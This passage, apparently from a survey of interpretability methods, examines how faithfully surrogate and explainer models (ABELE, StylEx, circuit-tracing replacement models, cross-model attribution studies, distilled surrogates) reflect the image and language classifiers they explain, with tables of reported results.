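The saliency map is less informative because it uses neither the counter-examples nor the target's scores. Guidotti and colleagues interpret a pixel with no difference as one that must stay the same to keep the target's answer. But the corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so they show no difference whether or not the target would respond to a change there.

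### Fidelity and stability

Guidotti and colleagues explained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes. They measured fidelity as how often the tree's top prediction matched the target's on the generated points.

LIME, a widely used method, hides patches of an image and fits a linear model to the target classifier's responses. ABELE was more faithful than LIME to the random forests on all three datasets, but slightly less faithful to the neural networks. The abstract's claim that ABELE outperforms existing explainers in fidelity therefore holds only for the random forests. ABELE's fidelity varied less from image to image than LIME's for both kinds of classifier.

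These scores also cover different inputs, and Burger showed that a fidelity score depends heavily on the inputs it covers. LIME's neighbours are photographs with parts hidden, while ABELE's are decoded images. The decoded images were rough copies. On new CIFAR-10 images, the autoencoder's typical error was 45 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, more than double its error on its training images. A tree could match the target perfectly on such copies and still fail to match it on the original photographs.

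To measure stability, Guidotti and colleagues added random noise to each image without changing the target's answer. They divided the change in the saliency map by the change in the image and took the largest ratio, so lower values are better. The last column is for a map of the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, and a random forest has no such gradient.

| Target | Images | ABELE | LIME | Gradient |
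|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.380 | 1.485 | 0.393 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.455 | 1.616 | 0.415 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.898 | 0.468 |
| Random forest | MNIST | 0.371 | 1.451 | – |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.453 | 1.464 | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.520 | 1.460 | – |

ABELE is much more stable than LIME and about as stable as the gradient. Guidotti and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, since autoencoders tend to remove noise. By that account, the stability comes from the explainer and is not evidence of fidelity. Even a method that returned the same map for every image would get the best possible stability score, which is zero.

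### A map of the images, not of the target

The target computes its answer from $h_T(g_T(x))$, while ABELE's tree computes $c(E(x))$. The encoder $E$ learned from images alone, so the explanation doesn't use the target's representation $g_T(x)$. Even a perfectly faithful tree shows only which variations in the image change the answer, not how the target computes it.

ABELE explains the random forests in exactly the same way as neural networks, even though they have no layers of activations. The change of coordinates $A$ from the first section alters a network's internals but none of its outputs, so ABELE would give the same explanation before and after the change if it made the same random choices.

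The explanation is also limited to variations that the decoder can produce. Suppose the autoencoder was trained on digits in which every seven was red, as in Smith and colleagues' coloured MNIST. One latent number might then control both colour and shape. The tree could predict the target's outputs from that number, but it would not show whether the target used colour or shape.

### Skin lesions

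The autoencoder becomes harder to train as images get more complex. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) applied ABELE to a 50-layer network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight classes. The network's average recall across the classes was 0.838 on held-out images from its own dataset, but 0.488 on the official test set, which also contains lesions outside those classes. Ordinary training of the autoencoder led to persistent mode collapse.

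In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021) overcame most of the collapse by starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and adding layers in stages until the network could handle 224 by 224. They also added noise and let the discriminator compare whole batches of vectors to detect when they were too alike. They report that the reconstruction error still ranged from 0.08 for the most common class to 0.24 for the rarest, so the explanations use the least accurate images for the lesions that doctors have seen least often.

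*Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for one mole. According to the rule, the target classifies the image as "mole" if latent number 7 is above −1.01 and five other latent numbers satisfy similar conditions. If number 7 is −1.01 or lower, the classification changes to "basal cell carcinoma", a skin cancer. The rule doesn't identify what number 7 controls, so the user interface shows the decoded images instead. The target classified 41 of the 100 images around this mole as moles, so a tree that always predicted "mole" would already have a fidelity of 41%.

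The abstract of *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* calls this space "the model's latent space" and reports clear separations between common kinds of lesion. In the 2021 paper, a random forest distinguished melanoma from benign keratosis with 85.6% accuracy after the researchers reduced the 256 latent numbers to two. But the latent space belongs to the autoencoder, which they trained separately from the classifier. The separation shows that the photographs of the two conditions differ, but it isn't evidence that the classifier's own representation separates them.

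Metta and colleagues also surveyed 156 people, some of them medical experts. Participants used ABELE's examples and counter-examples to choose between two diagnoses and were right 82% of the time. Nobody did this task without the explanations, so the result doesn't show how much they helped.

Participants also rated their confidence in the classifier's answer before and after seeing an explanation, and the average rose from 67.7% to 77.1%. The largest rise, of 22%, was for the only image the classifier had misclassified, where confidence had started at 53.1%. The explanation may well have been faithful, since it consisted of other images to which the classifier gave the same label, but it made people more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Medical experts became more cautious after the mistake, with their average confidence falling from 78.0% over the five questions before it to 64.0% over the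 four after it.

### Generators trained with the classifier

A generator that learns from images alone may fail to reproduce the details that matter to the target. StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces, deals with this by including the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder compresses an image $x$, and the generator uses the result and the target's output for $x$ to produce a reconstruction $x'$. A discriminator pushes the generator towards realistic images, and one further loss compares the target's outputs for the two versions:

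$$L_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This loss penalises a reconstruction that looks right to a person but changes the target's output. Its gradient has to pass through the target, so StylEx needs more access to the target than ABELE does.

After training, StylEx searches the generator's "style" numbers, which control features such as the shape of an eye. It raises and lowers each number and keeps those with the largest average effect on the target's score. To test them, the researchers measured how often changing up to ten style numbers flipped the target's decision, using 1,000 images for each classifier. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

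| Target classifier | Flipped, generator trained without it | Flipped, generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but without it, the generated retinal scans all fell into the "healthy" class, so no change to the style numbers could show what the target treats as disease. ABELE's autoencoder also learns without the classifier and could miss small signs of disease in the same way. The figure for cats and dogs is low because the two animals differ in many ways. Changing 40 style numbers flipped 94% of those decisions.

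A generator trained to get a particular output from a classifier might do so with patterns too faint for people to notice, as adversarial examples do. *Explaining in Style* partly checks for this with a user study. Participants watched two animations of one style number's effect, then chose which of two other animations showed the same effect. They were right 92% to 98% of the time across four classifiers, while guessing would give 50%. The changes were therefore visible and consistent, although a faint pattern could still have accompanied them and caused some of the flips.

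*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests latent changes by swapping codes between images. Its encoder splits each image into a class code of eight numbers and an individual code for everything else. Training swaps the class codes of two images from different classes. The decoder must turn the new combinations into realistic images of the swapped classes, and swapping the codes back must restore the originals.

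On new images, the target assigned 88.8% to 98.5% of the swapped versions to the intended class, depending on the dataset, compared with 15.7% to 82.2% for the closest earlier method, ICAM-reg. Xie and colleagues also covered the regions each explainer ranked most important and measured how far the target's probability of the correct class fell. Their method caused the largest average fall on all five datasets, although the margin was sometimes small. On chest X-rays, the average fall was 0.917, compared with 0.912 for the next best method.

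Using the target to judge the swapped images during training is optional, though. By default, a separate part of the discriminator learns to recognise the classes and judges the images instead. If that part learns from the true labels, the class code will describe what distinguishes the classes in the data. Any accurate classifier would then probably accept most of the swaps, whatever evidence it used. As with transition error, an independently trained classifier would be a useful baseline.

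One of Xie and colleagues' findings supports this interpretation. In their map of retinal scans, eyes with drusen (small deposits under the retina) lay close to the path from healthy eyes to eyes with a more serious condition that drusen can lead to. They present this agreement with medical knowledge as a strength, and it is one for studying the disease. But a faithful map of a target that had learned the disease wrongly should conflict with medical knowledge.

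### Object parts from the target's own feature maps

Working with a network's real activations avoids the main weakness of ABELE, but it isn't enough to explain a classifier. *From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue et al., 2025) searched for short algebraic formulas that turn embeddings from frozen networks into class scores. The formulas classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images about as well as a strong neural network. However, they were fitted to the datasets' labels rather than to an existing classifier's outputs. They show one way to read the classes from the embeddings, and a classifier on top of the same network might use another.

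Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, distilled the internal features of a particular target. Their explainer network receives the feature maps of one of the target's middle layers and processes them along two tracks. In the interpretable track, each filter should respond to a single part of one kind of animal, such as a bird's head. The ordinary track handles textures and whatever else the parts leave out. The explainer adds the two together,

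$$v = p\,v_{\text{parts}} + (1-p)\,v_{\text{rest}}$$

and two further layers use $v$ to reconstruct the activations of two later layers in the target.

Training uses no discriminator and no labels. It minimises

$$L = \sum_{l}\lambda_l\,\lVert \hat z_l - z_l\rVert^2 \;-\; \eta\log p \;+\; \sum_f \lambda_f L_f$$

where $z_l$ is the target's activation vector at later layer $l$ and $\hat z_l$ is its reconstruction. The loss $L_f$ is low when filter $f$ responds at one place in images of its own animal and stays silent on the others. The middle term rewards a high $p$, so that as much as possible goes through the interpretable track.

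Zhang and colleagues checked the filters by measuring how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and a landmark, such as a bird's tail, varied from image to image. If a filter always responds to the head, this distance should vary little. On bird photographs, the variation fell from 0.137 for the filters of the target, a 16-layer image classifier called VGG-16, to 0.049 for the explainer's filters. In a task with six kinds of animal, it fell only from 0.128 to 0.109.

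The average value of $p$ was between 0.81 and 0.96 for three VGG networks and between 0.58 and 0.71 for AlexNet, an older design. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 80% of the signal in the VGG networks came from interpretable filters. In a shorter version of the paper, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019) go further and interpret a $p$ of 0.96 to mean that object parts can represent about 96% of the target's feature information.

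That interpretation is too strong, because $p$ is a trainable weight and the loss pushes it up directly. The two tracks are scaled to similar strength before they are added, but later layers can amplify a weak signal, so information with a weight of 0.04 may still be essential. Switching off the ordinary track and measuring how much the target's answers change would test more directly how much the parts account for.

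### Putting the reconstruction back into the target

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the target's activations with the explainer's reconstruction and ran the rest of the target to complete the classification. This substitution test is stricter than checking whether two models give the same answers, because the reconstruction has to work with the target's read-out. The sign-flipped surrogate in the four-input example would fail it completely. Unlike ordinary stitching, the test has no trainable layer that could correct such a mismatch.

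The table gives classification errors for the six kinds of animal. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues trained the explainer on a classification loss instead of the reconstruction loss.

| Target | Original activations | Reconstruction | Explainer trained to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 6.12% | 6.62% | 5.22% |
| VGG-S | 5.95% | 6.97% | 5.43% |
| VGG-16 | 2.03% | 2.17% | 2.49% |

The reconstruction raised the error by about one point at most, so it kept most of what the target needs to classify these animals. But the error rate is the wrong score for this test. For two of the targets, the explainer trained to classify (last column) had a lower error than the target itself, although it never had to reproduce the target's features. Zhang and colleagues rightly don't count it as an explanation.

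Agreement with the target's original answers would be a better score, but even full agreement wouldn't test what the read-out discards. The test also covers both tracks together, so a good result doesn't show that the object parts alone would have been enough.

### Counting what the surrogate leaves out

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Their "replacement model" swaps some of the original network's internal layers (the multilayer perceptrons) for a large set of features, few of them active at a time. The features are trained to reproduce those layers' outputs, and researchers then try to interpret each one. In an 18-layer model, replacing all of these layers left the most likely next word-piece unchanged for only about half of the test prompts.

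To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the features miss. If $m_l$ is the original output of layer $l$ at some position in the text and $\hat m_l$ is the features' reconstruction, the error is

$$e_l = m_l - \hat m_l$$

The replacement model also keeps the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions. With the errors included, it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because it would occur even if the features were poor.

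The evidence is how much the errors influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the output, with each error as a separate node. They then calculate the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through features rather than errors. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary track has a similar role to these errors, but its weight comes from a loss that rewards making it look small. The errors in a replacement model are a more reliable measure because they come from subtraction after training. However, an error node has no incoming connections in the graph, so a researcher can see that something the features missed affected the answer but can't trace where it came from.

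## Eleven language models tested as surrogates for one another

Ameisen and colleagues could calculate what their features missed because they had the original model's activations. Only the company that runs a closed language model has its activations, so other researchers usually study an open model and hope that their findings also hold for the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether such findings carry over by treating eleven existing language models as surrogates for one another. They didn't train any model to imitate another, so their results concern inference from surrogate to target, not a distillation method.

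The researchers ran five open models themselves: Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They queried the other six (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llamas) through services that return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The eleven models formed 55 pairs. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a Wikipedia passage.

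### One number that a closed model reveals

A language model turns its final latent vector $z$ into a log-probability for each token $t$ by taking the dot product with that token's read-out vector, $u_t$, and subtracting a constant $C$ that is the same for every token. The services return too few tokens to calculate $C$, but it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}\mid x) - \log P(\text{false}\mid x) = z\cdot(u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

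This difference is the log-odds. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.3, the log-odds are $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An ordinary query therefore reveals how far the hidden vector $z$ extends along one direction, $v$. The equation holds only approximately because Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE".

To find out what an answer depends on, they deleted one segment $i$ of the prompt and queried the model again. The attribution of that segment is

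$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}) = \Delta z\cdot v = \lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without the segment and $\Delta z$ is the resulting change in the latent vector. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1, its attribution is 2. The last expression separates the size of the latent change from its alignment with $v$. A large change at right angles to $v$ has no effect on the answer.

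Chlenski and colleagues compared models at four levels. All four scores are squared correlations, $r^2$, across prompts or segments.

| Level | Score | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | $r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$ | Class scores |
| Attribution fidelity | $r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$ | Class scores |
| Mechanistic fidelity | $r^2(m_S, m_T)$ | Internal activations |
| Cross-level fidelity | $r^2(m_S, \Delta\ell_T)$ | Class scores |

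Here $m$ is an internal signal: the size of the latent change, its alignment with $v$, or the model's attention to a segment.

The choice of $r^2$ has a geometric justification. Suppose some matrix $A$ maps the surrogate's latents to the target's, $z_T = Az_S$, and its transpose maps the target's read-out direction to a multiple of the surrogate's, $A^\top v_T = c\,v_S$ for some number $c$. Then $\ell_T = c\,\ell_S$ on every prompt, the same holds for attributions, and $r^2$ is 1. A low $r^2$ therefore rules out a close relationship of this kind, but a high $r^2$ doesn't establish one, because different latents can produce matching outputs.

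### What agreed and what did not

The table gives the median $r^2$ across pairs on BoolQ. The rows that compare an internal signal with itself cover only the ten pairs of open models.

| Surrogate's signal | Target's signal | Sentences deleted | Single words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Log-odds | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attribution | Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Size of latent change | Size of latent change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
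| Alignment with $v$ | Alignment with $v$ | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Mean attention | Mean attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of latent change | Size of attribution | 0.108 | 0.205 |
| Alignment with $v$ | Attribution | 0.257 | 0.035 |
| Mean attention | Attribution | 0.002 | 0.002 |

One model's sentence attributions account for less than half of the variation in another's, and its single-word attributions account for only about a sixth. Attention agrees almost perfectly across models but does not predict which way a sentence pushes another model's answer. Signals that require access to a model's internals predict its attributions worse than another model's attributions do, even though obtaining the other model's attributions requires only queries. Chlenski and colleagues call this the "access–validity inversion".

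A possible explanation is that two models can react equally strongly to a deletion while their answers shift in opposite directions. The cosine between the latent change and $v$ was usually near zero and reached only about 0.4, so most of a deletion's effect on the latent has no bearing on the choice between "true" and "false".

Some distillation methods train the surrogate to match the target's attention. If attention already agrees at 0.904 between models not trained to match, an attention-matching loss has little left to improve, and a low loss wouldn't show that the surrogate relies on the same sentences as the target.

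The internal signals are somewhat more useful than the table suggests. Attention is never negative, so it can't indicate the direction of an effect, but it does better at predicting the size of an attribution, with an $r^2$ of 0.20. The figures for latent change also include deletions of the instructions, which alter every model's latent a lot but its answer very little. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement on the size of the change falls from 0.843 to 0.599, but the surrogate's latent change explains 0.425 of the size of the target's attribution, up from 0.108. An open model's activations can therefore give a fair idea of how much a sentence matters to another model, but not of which answer the sentence favours.

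Models can also agree on attributions when they agree poorly on alignment. On passage sentences, the open models' agreement was 0.137 for alignment and 0.394 for attributions. One likely reason is that a deletion that barely affects the latent still has an alignment value, which is mostly noise, but contributes almost nothing to the attributions.

Chlenski and colleagues also compared the open models' latents with CKA. Pairs with a higher CKA agreed more on predictions but less on attributions. Ten pairs from five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to use CKA as evidence that two models rely on the same parts of an input.

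Agreement on attributions also appears late in the network. When they applied $v$ to the activations of earlier layers, $r^2$ stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the network and then rose to 0.40 at the end. With random directions in place of $v$, $r^2$ ended at 0.11, so roughly a quarter of the final agreement does not depend on the choice between "true" and "false".

Other tests also found more agreement on predictions than on attributions. On WinoGrande, where the model must choose which of two options fills a blank, median agreement was 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions. Models agreed even less on the effects of changing the instructions than on the effects of deleting text. On 400 problems about whether one text implies another, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed at 0.84 on predictions, but at only 0.095 on the shifts caused by a set of alternative instructions.

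### How much of the prediction score is agreement on the answer

Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their true answer and found that the scores for agreement on answers and agreement on reasons aren't on a common scale. These figures alone therefore don't show that models agree on answers much more than on reasons.

Suppose two models give log-odds that average +5 on the half of the questions whose answer is "true" and −5 on the rest, and each model's log-odds vary independently of the other's with a standard deviation of 2. Across all the questions, $r^2$ would be 0.74, but among questions with the same answer it would be zero. The high overall score would show only that both models usually answer correctly. The $r^2$ for attributions isn't inflated in this way, because each attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the part that depends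 only on the answer cancels.

The actual results show a strong effect of this kind.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models correct, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models correct, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

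Among questions with the same true answer, the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses among those that both models answer correctly. The reversal also needs caution, because keeping only correct answers to questions with the same true answer puts both models' log-odds on the same side of zero, which can by itself lower their correlation. Chlenski and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for the overall scores.

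The claim that prediction fidelity exceeds attribution fidelity therefore depends on how one groups the questions. Attribution fidelity is moderate regardless of the grouping, staying between 0.43 and 0.56 in every row after the first, so even when two models are both right, one model's attributions leave almost half of the variation in the other's unexplained.

An early abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for applying findings from one model to another. The current version drops "necessary". The lower rows of the table support the change, because attributions agree moderately well in them even though the log-odds hardly agree.

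Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94. The ten pairs that include Qwen-0.5B probably contribute to that, because Qwen-0.5B matched no other model well on either measure. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found no consistent relationship when it used one model to identify the sources behind another model's actions. Several surrogates that seldom reproduced an action identified its sources as well as surrogates that reproduced it more often. But that comparison scored the surrogates against sources marked by annotators, so a surrogate could score well by finding the source that justifies an action, even if the acting model had relied on something else.

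### The lowest and highest scores to expect

Two models may agree on attributions for reasons unrelated to what a sentence contains. Deleting the question, for example, tends to make any model less likely to give its original answer. To estimate this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, taken from prompts with the same true answer and the same answers from both models. The median $r^2$ after shuffling was 0.175, over a third of the observed 0.451. For passage sentences alone, it was 0.017, compared with an observed 0.404, so the passage-only score better measures whether two models use the same evidence.

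At the other extreme, a closed model doesn't perfectly reproduce its own attributions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model, then

$$r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T) \le \rho_S\,\rho_T$$

provided the noise in the runs is independent. The open models gave identical results every time, while $\rho$ was 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. Even that pair could have reached 0.913. Dividing each pair's score by its own ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

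Missing data are a bigger concern. The services return only the 19 most likely tokens, and when a model is nearly certain of one answer, the other answer may not be among them. The analysis leaves out segments where this happens, which removes about a quarter of the data for pairs that include GPT-4.1. The closed models' scores therefore don't cover the cases where those models were most confident.

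### When Qwen identifies GPT-4o's evidence

An average of 0.451 might combine prompts on which the surrogate is a good guide with others on which it is a poor one. A researcher would want to know in advance which are which. Chlenski and colleagues found a way to estimate this from the surrogate alone. They define the support that sentence $i$ gives to a model's own answer as

$$s_i = \Delta\ell_i \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\ell)$$

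and rank the prompts by the surrogate's largest $s_i$ among the passage sentences. A high value means that one sentence strongly supports the surrogate's answer.

When Qwen 2.5-14B was the surrogate for GPT-4o, the same passage sentence most influenced both models on 82% of the prompts in the top third and 47% of the rest. On the top third, picking a sentence at random would be right 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would be right 63% of the time. Much of Qwen's success therefore comes from easy cases, but it does a good deal better than word matching. Across all six closed targets, Qwen's match rate was 76% to 86% on the top third and 43% to 53% on the rest. Llama 3.1-8B did nearly as well.

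Ranking the prompts by the surrogate's confidence didn't help. With Qwen as the surrogate, the median match rate across targets was 57% on the third of prompts with the highest confidence and 61% on the rest. A model can give an answer with high confidence without depending on any one sentence, for instance when several sentences support it.

The method works best for the answer "true", which a single sentence often states outright. The answer "false" may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. When Qwen answered "false", its match rate was only 53% to 68%, even on prompts with high support.

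It also fails on some of the target's mistakes, where an explanation would be most valuable. When the target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts. When only the target was wrong, the rate fell to between 40% and 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. Anyone investigating a mistake should therefore first check whether the surrogate makes it too.

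These results apply only to tasks with a few fixed answers. Most use of language models involves free-form text, which has no single pair of tokens to compare. Deleting a sentence can also produce a prompt unlike those the models normally process, and deleting a word often makes the prompt ungrammatical, so some of the disagreement may concern odd inputs more than the original ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer closed models may behave differently. The method can't be applied to the Claude and GPT-5 families because their services don't return log-probabilities.

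### Would distillation narrow the gap?

A surrogate trained on the target's outputs might agree with the target more closely than a model that somebody else trained for another purpose. Chlenski and colleagues didn't test this, but several studies of smaller networks have compared distilled surrogates' attributions with those of their targets.

The closest comparison is in Wang, Li and Sun's *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). They distilled a 12-layer BERT into a 6-layer surrogate that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For each word, they measured how strongly small changes in its input vector affect the probability of the model's answer, then correlated these values between the two models.

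| Training signal | Same answer as target | Correlation of word attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 93.7% | 0.312 |
| Scores and activations | 93.7% | 0.316 |
| Scores and gradients | 94.3% | 0.497 |
| Scores, activations and gradients | 94.9% | 0.535 |

Ordinary distillation left a wide gap between how well the surrogates matched the target's answers and how well they matched its attributions. Matching activations hardly changed this gap, and only a loss on the gradients made a large difference. Wang and colleagues give no attribution score for a surrogate trained without the target, so it is unclear how much of the 0.312 attribution score came from distillation.

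Ojha and colleagues did include such a baseline for image classifiers. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they counted how often the target's Grad-CAM map was more similar to a distilled surrogate's map than to an independent one's. For every method they tried, this happened more often than the 50% expected by chance, but matching a middle layer raised the rate less than matching scores did. Distillation therefore brings attributions closer, though this count doesn't measure how close they become.

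Matching activations seems to help more when the loss focuses on the activations that affect the answer. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) first find the directions in each layer that contribute most to the margin between the target's top two classes. The surrogate then learns to match only those directions, through an adapter that can rotate its activations but not stretch them. Its pixel attributions correlated better with the target's than those of a surrogate distilled from scores or one trained to match activations more broadly. This fits the finding that most of a latent change has no effect on the answer. But the tests that remove one part of the method at a time report only accuracy, so they don't show whether the choice of directions improved the attributions.

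A more direct approach puts the explanation into the loss. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, minimise

$$L = L_{\text{scores}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(E_T(x), E_S(x)\big)\big]$$

where $E_T(x)$ and $E_S(x)$ are the two models' attribution maps for the class that the target predicts. They used two targets with deliberately different maps. One target's maps overlapped the boxes around objects by 21.3%, and the other's by 49.7%. Surrogates distilled from scores alone had overlaps of 31.6% and 35.7%, nearly the same whichever target they had learned from. With the extra loss, the overlaps were 24.8% and 45.7%, much closer to those of their own targets. The loss rewards exactly this resemblance, so the result shows that a surrogate can learn the target's maps, not that it computes its answers in the same way.

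Comparing a surrogate's attribution maps with the objects in the photographs can't replace comparing them with the target's maps. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a 152-layer image classifier into a 34-layer one and measured how much of each attribution map fell on the labelled object. For the detailed maps, this share was lower with distillation than without it in all five settings of the distillation loss. They interpret this as a failure to transfer fine detail, but the share would also fall if the surrogate faithfully copied a target's reliance on the background.

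The methods with the largest gains need gradients or activations from the target, which a closed model doesn't provide. Attribution by deletion needs only scores. A researcher could therefore query the target on each prompt with and without each segment, and train the surrogate to minimise

$$\big(\ell_S(x) - \ell_T(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i \big(\Delta\ell_S(x,i) - \Delta\ell_T(x,i)\big)^2$$

For sentences on BoolQ, this would take about 31,000 queries, one for each prompt and one for each deleted sentence. None of these studies tried it. A fair test would use passages kept out of training and compare the result with a surrogate trained the same way on a different target. Even a perfect score would support claims only about which sentences the target relies on, not about the features it computes from them.

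## Surrogates that agree on familiar inputs and fail on new ones

Researchers usually test a surrogate on held-out inputs, but these tend to come from the same source as the training data. People often need explanations for unusual inputs, which such a test may hardly cover. Several studies have found surrogates that closely matched their targets on familiar inputs but diverged on new ones.

### Matching brackets

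*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) trained small language models on strings of brackets such as "([]{})". The strings use 20 types of bracket, and each bracket must close before the one outside it. To predict which type closes next, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In the 200,000 training strings, the nesting depth (the number of brackets open at once) never exceeded 10.

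Each model was a transformer with two layers. A transformer computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for every position in a text, and passes more information between positions whose query and key match well. In the trained models, the first layer roughly tracked the depth, and the second used it to locate the unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step and left the rest of the network unchanged, so the original network is the target and the simplified one is the surrogate. They tried three simplifications:

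- They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that account for most of their size, and projected every key and query onto the first few of these directions.
- They grouped the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
- They kept the vectors but gave all the attention to the single best-matching position, which requires no data.

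The familiar test strings had the same pattern of opening and closing as some training string, but with different bracket types. The target made no mistakes on these, and a surrogate that kept only 4 of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction nearly every time. On strings with new patterns, the target was still almost perfect, but the surrogate often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the target's accuracy was about 75%, and the surrogate again agreed with it less often than on familiar strings. Clustering gave similar results. Anyone who relied on these surrogates would have underestimated the target's accuracy on new strings.

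The third simplification matched the target on everything except the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the target.

The reduced vectors encoded whether the depth was odd or even, but were less precise about the depth itself. As a result, the surrogate often attended to an earlier bracket, an even number of positions from the correct one. With eight dimensions, the surrogate did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the target still succeeded.

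Long patterns almost never repeat, so the familiar test strings were all short, with at most 30 symbols. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings generated the same way as the training strings, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The surrogate therefore failed on ordinary strings too, and did well only on an easy subset. The 1,000 strings used to find the main directions came from the same source, so a lack of suitable data can hardly explain the failure on long strings. The missing information was probably present in the vectors, but too weak to be among the main directions.

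### Completing code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on new Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each model had 16 attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms with their own keys and queries. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the target had predicted correctly.

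Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was small for spaces and keywords, which the nearby text largely determines, and larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function. One head seemed to specialise in copying such words. Reducing its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of the repeated-word predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. A test on Java alone would have given some warning of this, whereas the four-dimensional bracket surrogate had looked almost perfect.

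Some changes of input caused no gap. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the next bracket. When the task was to turn written instructions into commands, agreement was as good for new combinations of words as for familiar ones, but slightly worse for longer sequences. All the models were small, and each test simplified one component, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a surrogate of a whole modern network.

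### A small direction that decides the answer

Friedman and colleagues suggest that their surrogates kept the most strongly represented features, which were enough for easy inputs, and lost weaker ones that the target needed for harder inputs. A target with two latent numbers shows how this can happen. Its score is

$$a = z_1 + 10z_2$$

and it chooses a class by the sign of $a$. One surrogate drops $z_2$ and uses $z_1$ alone as its score. Another keeps both numbers but reverses the sign of $z_2$.

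| Input | Target's latent | Target's score | Score without $z_2$ | Score with $z_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (−3, 0.1) | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Familiar | (−3, −0.1) | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Familiar | (3, 0.1) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Familiar | (3, −0.1) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | (−0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
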